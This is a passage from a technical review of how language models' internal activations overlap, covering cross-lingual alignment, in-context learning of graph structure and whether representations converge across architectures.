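| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Removing all the tokens the two languages shared lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while shuffling the words within sentences during training lowered it by 8 to 17 points more. When the second language's sentences were random words drawn at their natural frequencies, accuracy fell to 34–36%, so matching word frequencies alone is almost useless.

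These scores measure performance, not the similarity of activations. Dufter and Schütze (2020) compared the vectors directly in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*. They trained a small BERT on a simplified English New Testament and a Fake-English copy of it, then found each token's nearest neighbour in the other language. At the input layer, the nearest neighbour was the correct counterpart 88% of the time, compared with almost never in an untrained model.

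Dufter and Schütze's variations suggest why the later GPT-style model failed to align its clones. They had used the same verses in both languages. When they instead used half the verses for English and the other half for Fake-English, correct matches fell from 88% to 28%. In the GPT-style experiment, too, each text appeared in only one clone.

BERT also linked the two languages in three ways. They shared position embeddings (vectors that mark the first token, the second token and so on) and special markers, and training sometimes replaced a token with a random one from either language. The researchers combined word and sentence matching at two layers into one score, which was 0.70 for the original model, 0.12 when they removed all three links, and 0.00 when they also made the model much larger. A large model apparently doesn't have to reuse its weights as much for both languages.

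### Shared weights and matching use

If common tokens matter so little in BERT, the shared layers are the obvious alternative. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested both in models with eight layers. They gave each language its own copy of some weights, and measured the average change in XNLI accuracy for French, Russian and Chinese after fine-tuning on English:

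| What the languages no longer had in common | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Tokens | −1.1 |
| Embeddings and output weights | −4.5 |
| Layers 1–3 | −3.4 |
| Layers 1–6 | −22.6 |
| Embeddings, output weights and layers 1–6 | −29.6 |

The largest drops may overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers kept the separate layers fixed during fine-tuning. With six separate layers, only two were left to adapt to the task. But a general lack of adaptable layers would not explain why accuracy fell much further in Chinese than in French.

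Wu and colleagues also trained separate BERT models on single languages, with no shared weights. A rotation fitted to known translations aligned the vectors of two models fairly well. Since a rotation doesn't change the cosines between a model's vectors, the models had learned similar arrangements of words, but in different orientations. The raw vectors for "January" and "janvier" would therefore not have been close.

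Shared weights solve the problem of orientation, because the same matrices have to work for both languages, which favours vectors in a common space. But which words end up close together in that space depends on which words have matching uses. The shared weights alone don't place "January" nearer to "janvier" than to "gravier" (gravel). In the experiment with random words at natural frequencies, the two languages shared all their layers, but their words had no matching uses.

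### When word order differs

The studies by K and by Wu seem to show that a common vocabulary hardly matters. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, found an exception. They paired English with altered versions of itself and compared two ways of fine-tuning, on normal English and directly on the altered language. On XNLI, fine-tuning on normal English gave an accuracy that was lower by:

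- 2 points if the altered version used different tokens
- 3 points if it used the same tokens in reverse order
- 19 points if it used different tokens in reverse order

Shared tokens and shared word order can each make up for the absence of the other. If two languages share tokens, "January" has the same embedding in both, whatever the word order. Matching patterns of use can also lead the model to represent the two versions of a word similarly when the tokens differ but the word order is the same. When the languages share neither tokens nor word order, the model has little basis for matching their words.

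Reversal is especially informative because neighbouring words stay neighbours, so a method like word2vec, which ignores order, would find the same statistics in both languages. But when Dufter and Schütze reversed their Fake-English, the correct matches at the input layer fell from 88% to about 1%, although the model predicted missing words almost as well as before. An attention head that collects information from the previous word in English would have to collect it from the next word in reversed English. The same weights can't easily do both, so matching use leads to overlap only if the shared layers can process it in the same way in both languages.

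This also explains why K and colleagues lost so little accuracy in Hindi, even though its word order differs from English. The two languages use different scripts and share few tokens, so there was little to remove. Natural differences in word order are also milder than a complete reversal. When Deshpande and colleagues reordered English only as far as French grammar requires, removing the shared tokens lowered the score by just 3 points.

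They also measured how often a token's nearest neighbour in the other language was its own counterpart. Across their language variants, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.94 with how well XNLI accuracy carried over. They tested only a handful of variants, though, and changes such as reversing the word order could affect the match rate and the accuracy transfer separately.

### Common tokens in GPT-style models

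More recent evidence gives common tokens a larger role. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained GPT-style models on English and one other language. They controlled which tokens the languages had in common without changing how the tokenizer split the text. To sort the tokens by meaning, they used another model's activations. After fine-tuning on English, the XNLI accuracies in the other language were:

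| Language | All common tokens | Only those with similar meanings | Only those with different meanings | None |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 60.4% | 55.9% | 36.4% |
| Arabic | 61.3% | 61.1% | 49.4% | 32.9% |

Without shared tokens, the GPT-style models' accuracy was close to chance in Chinese and Arabic, whereas BERT had lost only about a point. So the earlier conclusion doesn't hold for transformers in general. The GPT-style models lacked BERT's random replacements and read only from left to right, but they also differed in size and training data, so the cause of the gap is uncertain.

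Even shared tokens with different meanings in the two languages helped. They may give the shared layers an initial link between the languages, after which context can align the rest. But they also produced misleading overlap. Kallini and colleagues compared the middle-layer activations of the same string in two languages, for 500 strings with similar meanings and 500 with different meanings. In Chinese, Arabic, Turkish and Swahili models where only the strings with different meanings were shared tokens, those strings had more similar activations than the strings with similar meanings. Some of this similarity is automatic because a shared token has the same embedding in both languages.

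Strings with similar meanings were still more alike, by 0.5 to 1.0 standard deviations, when they shared no tokens. Being used in the same way therefore produced some excess overlap without any shared surface form, though less than the 1.3 standard deviations or more in the models where these strings shared tokens.

### Alignment without transfer

The number of tokens a tokenizer has for each language also affects overlap. A tokenizer that covers hundreds of languages splits many words into short fragments, and a fragment that occurs in many unrelated words has no clear counterpart in another language.

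von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested the effect with 39 models of about a billion parameters each. Some learned one language, and others learned English together with German, French, Arabic or Chinese. All the tokenizers had about 64,000 tokens, but the researchers built them to cover 419, 20, 5 or 2 languages.

Alignment was scored by how often a sentence and its translation were closer to each other than to any other sentence in the set. Overlap common to all sentences doesn't raise this score, so it measures excess overlap. Alignment in the first half of the network was generally higher when the tokenizer covered fewer languages. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, but at layer 10 with the two-language one. Chinese was a partial exception, with lower alignment under the two-language tokenizer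 than under the five-language one.

One might expect better-aligned models to gain more from learning two languages together. The researchers measured this gain, or transfer, by comparing a bilingual model with a model that had read the same number of tokens in the target language and nothing else:

transfer = (loss of the single-language model − loss of the bilingual model) / loss of the single-language model

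Adding English barely changed the loss on the other language. Average transfer was between −0.2% and −0.7% for all four tokenizers, with no significant difference between them. Transfer from English was positive for French and slightly negative for Arabic and Chinese with every tokenizer.

This doesn't contradict the 0.94 correlation that Deshpande and colleagues found. They measured whether a skill learned in one language worked in another, while von Rad and colleagues measured whether reading one language improved predictions in another. Alignment in the later layers was also high with every tokenizer. The better tokenizers mostly changed how early in the network the two languages aligned, which may not matter much for the final predictions.

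### Switching off neurons for facts

Similar activations don't prove that a model uses the same mechanisms for both languages. To test whether it does, von Rad and colleagues selected facts that a model knew in both languages and whose answers were spelled differently. For each fact and each language, they identified the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the answer. They then switched off one set or the other and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell in the target language.

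Switching off the neurons for a different fact also did considerable damage, 3 to 7 units of log-probability, compared with at most 0.02 for random neurons. Many of the neurons evidently support factual recall in general. The researchers therefore subtracted this damage before calculating the ratio

sharing = (extra damage from the other language's neurons) / (extra damage from the target language's own neurons)

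Suppose a model's own neurons for a fact cause a drop of 6, the other language's neurons cause a drop of 5, and neurons for different facts cause a drop of 4 in either case. The ratio is (5 − 4)/(6 − 4) = 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the other language's neurons mattered as much for that fact as the model's own.

With the two-language tokenizer instead of the 419-language one, the ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.56 for French, from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic and from 0.51 to 0.61 for German, but changed little for Chinese. For German, however, both kinds of damage shrank, and the ratio rose only because the damage from German's own neurons shrank more. A higher ratio therefore doesn't always mean that the other language's neurons have become more important.

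Models with better tokenizers also predict text better, which could by itself increase both alignment and sharing. After adjusting for model quality, the researchers still found about three quarters of the effect on alignment and roughly half to two thirds of the effect on sharing. They trained only one model for each combination of languages and tokenizer, so chance differences between training runs could affect the individual figures.

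The ablations are good evidence that both languages depend on some of the same neurons. They don't establish that similar activations cause this sharing, since the tokenizer could affect both the similarity and the sharing. A more direct test would change the alignment while keeping the tokenizer fixed, then repeat the ablations.

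## How much overlap comes from the prompt?

Training fixes a model's weights, but its activations also depend on the prompt. A long prompt can make the activations of two unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", much more alike.

### The graph-tracing task

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 common words at random on a 4 × 4 grid. They started at one word, moved repeatedly to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour, and wrote down each word they reached. The prompt was just this list, such as "apple bird milk sand", with no mention of a grid. In another version, the words formed a ring and the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

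The researchers gave these prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. For each word, they averaged the activations from its occurrences among the last 50 tokens, then plotted these averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. With a long enough prompt, the words formed a grid, with neighbours next to each other. Four other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results. In a ring that had "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, their activations were still close together in layer 6 but were on opposite sides by layer 26.

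To measure the effect, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours' activations:

energy = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², over all neighbouring pairs i and j

If the activations have length 1, each term equals 2 − 2cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), so the energy falls as neighbours become more similar. But it also falls if all the words become more similar. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 neighbouring pairs out of 120, so this ratio is 0.2 if neighbours are on average as close as other pairs. A lower value means that neighbours overlap more than other pairs. The paper also calculates a distance correlation, which is the correlation between how far apart two words' activations are and how many steps apart the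 words are on the grid.

In Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models, longer prompts generally lowered the energy ratio and raised the distance correlation, but in some cases the pattern appeared early and then weakened.

The models' predictions improved too. Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability that a model gives to valid next words. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then steeply, and the steep phase began later for larger grids. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the steep phase, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. The timing is some evidence for this, but the same process could improve the structure and the predictions at different speeds.

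### When the words already have an order

The days of the week already form a circle in the model's activations. Park and colleagues arranged them in a new ring in which neighbours were not consecutive days. The ordinary week still dominated the two main directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The energy fell only in those weaker directions, but the model's predictions still came to follow the new ring.

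Cosines can fail to reveal this. Suppose each day's activation is the sum of a position on the weekly circle, with squared length 3, and a perpendicular position on the new ring, with squared length 1. The new order is Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday. "Monday" and "Thursday" are neighbours on the new ring, which raises their cosine from −0.90 to −0.52. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are two steps apart around the new ring, which lowers their cosine from 0.62 to 0.41. By cosine, Monday is still much closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, although the model has represented the new order and can use it to predict the next word.

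### Copying from the previous word

Park and colleagues suggested that the model searches for the hidden structure by implicitly minimising the energy. They proved that activations with the lowest possible energy, under conditions that stop them from collapsing into one point, would produce the grid and ring plots. The proof doesn't explain why a transformer would minimise the energy.

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler mechanism, the induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. An induction head uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier in the text, and predicts it again. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a random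 walk, the predicted word is always a valid next step.

The geometry could be a side effect of the previous-token heads. Each occurrence of "apple" picks up a trace of the word before it, which is always one of its neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the vector for word i becomes approximately

eᵢ + the average of its neighbours' vectors

Suppose ten words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors of length 1. This step adds half of each neighbour's original vector to a word's own, so each new vector has a squared length of 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 1.5. Two neighbours have an inner product of ½ + ½ = 1, because each contains half of the other's original vector, so their cosine is 0.67. Words two steps apart share one neighbour, which gives a cosine of 0.17, and words further apart remain perpendicular. The vectors now reflect the ring, although the calculation used only adjacent words. When Arditi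 applied the same formula to random vectors for the 4 × 4 grid, the grid appeared in the plot.

Arditi also switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid still visible? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Switching off random heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. In the second row, the grid remained but the predictions became much worse, so the geometry alone is not enough for good predictions.

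Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so one step of mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of tokens to appear. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer an explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current word and its neighbours, averaging their vectors. These averages become stable in longer prompts, where each word's neighbours have appeared often enough. Each layer then mixes the vectors again.

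Repeated mixing preserves patterns that change slowly around the graph and removes those that change quickly. Suppose each layer gives every word on the ten-word ring half of its own vector and half of its neighbours' average. A wave that completes k cycles around the ring shrinks by a factor of ½ + ½cos(2πk/10) per layer. After ten layers, a wave with one cycle retains 37% of its height, while a wave with two cycles retains 1.4%. The slow wave encodes each word's position on the ring. The words' original meanings are unrelated to their positions, so most of the differences in meaning change quickly around the ring and fade. A component that is the same for every word doesn't shrink, so in this model mixing increases common overlap as well as excess overlap.

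Yang and colleagues assumed these attention patterns instead of deriving them from training, but found that the types in their theory accounted for more than 70% of the attention connections in a real model. In their account, attention can give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours in a prompt, much as word2vec does for words with similar neighbours in a corpus. This doesn't require a search for a hidden graph.

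### Evidence for more than copying

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for signs that Llama-3.1-8B also represents the graph as a whole. They mixed segments of walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, both graphs were visible along perpendicular directions in the activations. They argue that local copying would have produced a single blend.

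This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method that finds the main directions of variation always makes them perpendicular. The separation of the two graphs is still interesting, but neighbour mixing on the combined graph might also produce it. In a test of ring structure, the normalised energy, which is lower when neighbours are closer, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.828 as the prompt grew.

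They then paired a grid prompt with a ring prompt that ended in the same word, and replaced the activation at that word in the ring run with the one from the grid run. They measured how strongly the model favoured the word's grid neighbours over its ring neighbours. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the same preference as in the grid run), the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. A value near 1 is almost guaranteed at layer 30 of a 32-layer model, because the prediction is computed from the activation at this position and few layers remain to change it.

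Replacing the activation in the late layers also shifted the model's predictions toward grid neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the ring prompt. But the new activation came from the grid prompt, where those pairs probably had appeared, so the model could have copied the neighbours from that prompt.

A second intervention, steering, used one vector for all prompts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation in ring prompts from the average in grid prompts. Adding five times this difference to new ring prompts moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid, whereas random vectors of the same length moved it only 2%. The steering vector had much less effect on pairs that the prompt hadn't shown. The researchers conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work together. The steering result shows that the model uses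 some general information about whether the prompt comes from a grid or a ring, but the evidence that it infers unseen connections is weak.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li et al., 2026) tested unseen connections more directly. Each position on a 4 × 4 grid had four words with similar meanings, and one of the four was picked at random each time the walk reached that position. A prompt might contain "rain cat" and "snow dog" but never "rain dog". After about 2,000 tokens, Gemma 2 27B favoured such missing pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs it had seen.

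Approximate copying might explain this result, though exact copying can't. Because "rain" and "snow" already have similar activations from training, an induction head that matches earlier uses of "rain" may also match "snow" and predict "dog". Repeating the experiment with four unrelated words at each position would rule this out.

### Do models use the geometry?

Even if the geometry begins as a side effect of copying, later layers could still use it. Park and colleagues replaced a word's coordinates in the two main directions with those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 61% of the time in the ring, up from 20%, and 57% of the time in the grid, up from 17%.

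Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed three directions that contained most of the grid structure. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. The main directions also changed when the same words occupied different positions on the grid. We would expect them to stay the same if the model could place any set of words on a fixed internal map. Neighbour mixing builds the directions from the words' own vectors, so removing those directions may make the words harder to tell apart, which could account for some of the lost accuracy.

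Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use the geometry for anything besides continuing the walk. In one condition, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished response, which the model continued. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word. The geometry was about equally clear in both, but the models predicted valid words reliably only in the first condition.

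In a harder test, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "give the word two steps below this one", and the model had to apply the rule to another word. Open models did poorly on most versions. They reached about 40% on a 4 × 4 grid, but even this is weak evidence that they could apply the two-step rule. Only eight pairs of words on that grid fit the rule, and no word is in more than one. The six examples in the prompt therefore use 12 of the 16 words, leaving the query and three others, so a model that picked an unused word at random would be right a third of the time.

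When the prompt listed the words' coordinates, some models exceeded 75% accuracy, so an inability to learn the rule doesn't fully explain the failures. The grid structure was also weaker in the words' activations during the examples than during the walk. Reasoning models from 2025, such as GPT-5, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models may do better.

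Overlap between two activations is therefore poor evidence that a model can use the relationship between the words. After a walk, similar activations for "apple" and "bird" may mean only that the words appeared next to each other. To find out whether the model uses the similarity, we have to change the activations and measure the effect on the task of interest.

### Comparing concepts across prompts

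Ordinary prompts can also make activations overlap. In the list "January, February, March", attention can add part of the representation of "January" to the activation at "February", which raises the cosine similarity between the activations at the two words even if the model has learned no association between months. More generally, *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) found that activations are strongly correlated with the recent context.

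Subtracting the cosine of unrelated pairs removes the overlap caused by a shared template, but not the overlap caused by a walk or a list, because these bring some pairs closer than others. In the ten-word ring, neighbours had a cosine of 0.67 and distant words had a cosine of 0, so we would measure an excess overlap of 0.67 between neighbours with no learned relationship.

Averaging each word's activations over many prompts with different random arrangements removes the excess overlap, because each of the other nine words contributes equally to the average. Every pair then has a cosine of 0.29. Some common overlap remains because the same ten words always appear together, and removing it requires prompts with different surrounding words.

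To compare "January" with "February", it is better to put each word in the same large set of varied sentences, never using both in one sentence, and to compare the activations for "January" in one sentence with those for "February" in a different one. Sentences from natural text are less suitable because those about January and those about February may both mention snow. The measured similarity would then come partly from the surrounding words about winter, as well as from what the model learned about the months in training.

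The average can still hide large changes between prompts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple questions. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI model discusses its own consciousness. For questions such as "Do you experience qualia?", answers on the "true" side moved to the "false" side and vice versa, while answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they were. If the similarity between two concepts reversed in this way, its average over prompts could be close to zero even though the concepts were strongly related in each prompt. Studies should therefore also report how much the cosine varies between prompts.

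## Does the overlap stay the same when the architecture changes?

If the training text determines which concepts overlap, different architectures trained on the same text should place the same concepts close together. The circle of months, which appeared in both word2vec and Gemma, was one small example.

A fair test of the effect of architecture has to keep everything else the same. Two language models from different companies usually differ in architecture, but both were trained to predict the next token on overlapping collections of web text. If their activations are similar, the reason could be the data, the objective or the parts of the architecture they share. The amount of overlap can also differ between models even when the same concepts are closest. For example, "January" and "February" might be nearest neighbours in both models, with an excess overlap of 0.4 in one and 0.1 in the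 other.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if they differ in architecture and training data, or if one processes text and the other images. The representations would converge on a statistical model of the world that produced the data. One proposed reason is that larger models perform more tasks, so different models have more tasks in common. On this view, "January" and "February" have similar representations because the months themselves are related, and architecture matters less as models improve.

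The main evidence is that similarity scores rise with model size and capability. Gröger and colleagues showed that some scores rise even for unrelated models. If two models have d dimensions each and their activations are independent and spread evenly in all directions, their CKA on n inputs is not zero but about

d / (d + n)

With 1,000 inputs, this value is 0.43 for models with 768 dimensions and 0.80 for models with 4,096. Greater depth also tends to raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

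To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that each of its activations was paired with the other model's activation for a random text. They repeated this many times and treated a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. When the original score was a maximum over layers, they also took the maximum over layers for each shuffle. With this correction, the rise in CKA mostly disappeared. Larger models still agreed more on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

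This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the correction handles the maximum over layers, which leaves global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement differ in more than scale. CKA depends on the sizes of similarities, while nearest-neighbour agreement depends only on which inputs are near each other, so the contrast between them doesn't have to reflect a difference between global and local structure.

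*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) stresses that the answer also depends on what counts as the same representation. If two models count as equivalent whenever some linear map turns one model's activations into the other's, then with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, even unrelated models will almost always be equivalent. If all distances between activations must match instead, models with different widths and tokenizers generally won't be equivalent. Two models can also be equivalent on one set of inputs but not on another.

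The nearest-neighbour results matter most for related concepts, and they are the part of the evidence that held up after the correction. They support the idea that the models arrange inputs in a similar way, but we can't use them to determine whether the excess overlap is equally large in each model.

### Layers at similar depths

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 2,048 web texts, took the activation at the last token, and listed each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. For each pair of models, they then measured how closely the neighbour lists from every layer of one matched those from every layer of the other.

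Agreement was highest between layers at proportionally similar depths, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of ten neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, while layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none.

The models seem to go through a similar sequence of arrangements as depth increases. If the agreement came only from words that the texts share, we might expect the same neighbours at every depth. But neighbours don't have to be related in meaning. In the earlier layers, many of the climbing text's neighbours were about unrelated subjects but ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such obvious link in the later layers.

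All 24 models are transformers, so their shared design could explain the sequence just as well as their shared data. Wolfram and Schein cite a more informative comparison, a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to compare the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Instead of using attention, Mamba carries forward a summary of the text and updates it at each token. Layers at similar depths tended to be more alike in this comparison too.

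### Changing the data and the task

Comparisons of finished models can't separate the causes, because developers rarely change one thing at a time. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models, including image classifiers and GPT-style language models, and controlled what each pair had in common.

One experiment varied the fraction of training examples that both models saw. Another kept the data the same and changed the task. It used images made to show a coloured shape and a digit, with eight possible shapes, ten colours and ten digits. At the lowest level of task overlap, one model learned to name the shape and the other learned to name the digit. At the middle level, each model learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned all three attributes.

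More overlap in either the data or the task generally went with higher CKA, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. This is direct evidence that the activations of two models can become more or less alike while the architecture stays the same. The task experiment also shows how the objective determines which similarities a model needs. Giving two circles similar activations, whatever digits accompany them, helps a model name shapes but not digits.

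Both experiments leave something uncontrolled. Two models trained on different samples of children's stories still learn from nearly the same word statistics, even if they share no examples. In the image experiment, the number of labels rose from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. Models that must distinguish 800 kinds of image have to retain more information about each image, which could make the models more alike, apart from any effect of sharing a task.

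### Why untrained models agree

Some of the strongest evidence against convergence through learning comes from models that have learned nothing. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models from eight families and to untrained versions of them. The untrained models agreed more:

| Measure | Trained models | Untrained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
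| CKA | 0.612 | 0.864 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement, k = 5 | 0.435 | 0.592 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that the models start out similar and training makes them diverge.

The CKA figures are weak evidence for this. With 800 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models with 7 billion parameters, the formula above gives a CKA of 0.84 for unrelated activations. Real activations are less evenly spread, which lowers the chance score, and training can concentrate them further. CKA could therefore fall during training even if the models' activations became more similar. The result also depends on which layers are compared. In the trained models, CKA was 0.944 at the middle layers, compared with 0.864 in the untrained models. It averaged 0.875 before the layer at which a probe could first predict whether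 the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after it.

The neighbour agreement needs a different explanation, because chance would give only 5/799, or about 0.006. It probably comes from the inputs. When an untrained head averages the tokens of two ten-token prompts, the cosine between the averages is roughly the fraction of tokens they share. If prompt A has six tokens in common with B and two with C, the cosines are about 0.6 and 0.2. A second untrained model has different embeddings and weights but gives about the same cosines. Both models therefore make B the nearer neighbour of A, although neither has any information about what the prompts mean.

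The reasoning problems probably worked this way. They came from four benchmarks, on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, so problems from the same benchmark tend to have similar wording and length. Usama and Chang took the activations at the last token of each prompt. The CKA at the embedding layer was 0.000, which they attribute to differences between the tokenizers. But by the formula, even unrelated embeddings would score well above zero. An exact zero is more likely if every prompt ended with the same token, because subtracting the average would then leave nothing to compare. In that case, all the differences between prompts at that position came from earlier tokens through attention, as in the example.

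This kind of agreement is not evidence about related concepts with different names, which untrained models treat, on average, like unrelated ones. This may be why Cárdenas Piepereit's two untrained models, which were given concepts in different wordings, agreed on neighbours only at chance level. Nalagatla and colleagues got a similar result when they searched three untrained language models for meaningful dimensions. Only one of 600 candidates passed their test, and it responded to unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

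One could measure what the architecture adds by comparing each model's similarity table with a table that counts the words two prompts share. Only agreement that remains after accounting for those counts would need an explanation other than the inputs.

### What training does to the initial agreement

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, measured how much of an untrained model's arrangement survives. They compared the ten nearest neighbours of each input in image and text models:

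| Models compared | Agreement, image models | Agreement, text models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, same architecture family | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Untrained, different families | About 0.54 | About 0.35 |
| Trained and untrained | 0.09 to 0.28 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Architecture affects which inputs start out as neighbours, and training then changes most of those neighbours. The remaining overlap of 0.2 to 0.4 in text models is still well above chance. Some of it probably comes from shared words, which make two texts similar both before and after training.

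Agreement before training also predicted agreement after training, with a correlation of 0.91 across 42 pairs of text-model families and 0.69 across 21 pairs of image-model families. This is the best evidence here that architecture has a lasting effect, but it has a serious confound, because models from one family often share a developer, tokenizer and training data as well as a design. The 21 image pairs seem to include each of six families paired with itself, since six families otherwise form only 15 pairs. A family paired with itself would have high agreement before and after training even if architecture had no effect on what the models learned.

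Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found a sharper break between untrained and trained networks. For each of 162 image models, they calculated the similarities between 22,248 photographs and split the table into 50 patterns. Each pattern gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One might have high weights for food, for example, and another for round objects. They matched each model's patterns one to one with those of every other model and scored the match from 0 to 1, after correcting for chance:

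| Patterns from | Compared with | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained models | Untrained models | 0.223 |
| Untrained models | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |

Untrained models again agreed with each other slightly more than trained models did, but their patterns had almost nothing in common with those of the trained models. The agreement between trained models therefore doesn't seem to be left over from their architecture. In these image models, training replaced one common arrangement with another. The patterns that recurred most often across trained models were also the ones people most often described as showing a kind of object, such as animals or food.

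### Do trained models cluster by architecture?

The results of two studies of image models seem to conflict on how much architecture matters after training. Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models trained to classify the same set of images, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers. The type of architecture had no significant effect on how widely a model's patterns recurred in other models. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and images but different tasks, the type of task had a large effect on this.

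By contrast, Sirikova and Chan (2026), in *The Triangle of Similarity*, found that architecture family was the main predictor of similarity. Transformers formed one cluster, and convolutional networks formed a looser one. The models differed in training data and objective, and some of the convolutional networks had random weights. But the transformer cluster included both ordinary image classifiers and models trained to match images with captions, so a common objective can't fully explain why the transformers clustered together.

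The two results are compatible because models can cluster by architecture without architecture affecting their average similarity to other models. Suppose half of all models are convolutional networks and half are transformers, with a similarity of 0.3 between models of the same type and 0.1 between models of different types. The models form two clear clusters, but each has an average similarity of about 0.2 to the others. Mahner and colleagues' score is such an average. Their null result shows that common patterns aren't exclusive to one type of architecture, but it doesn't rule out clustering. It also doesn't rule out a moderate effect on the score itself, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of variance due to architecture extends to 29%.

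### Three architectures trained on the same text

The Parc models come closer to the comparison we need for language. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained 18 small models with three designs:

| Design | Parameters | How it uses earlier text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 160 million | Attention |
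| Mamba | 130 million | A running summary, updated at each token |
| RWKV | 169 million | A recurrent network, designed for fast training |

Each design has six versions with different random seeds. All the models use the same tokenizer, and for a given seed, the three designs were trained on the same text in the same order. Michaelov and colleagues saved each model at 73 points during training, for a total of 1,314 checkpoints.

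The analysis compares the models' predictions. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to words in ordinary sentences had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed. The predictions of all three architectures first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences. Training on the same text evidently leads these architectures to very similar predictions.

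Even if two models behave alike, activations for related concepts may overlap differently in each. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 proof by Braun and colleagues that networks can compute the same function with quite different representations.

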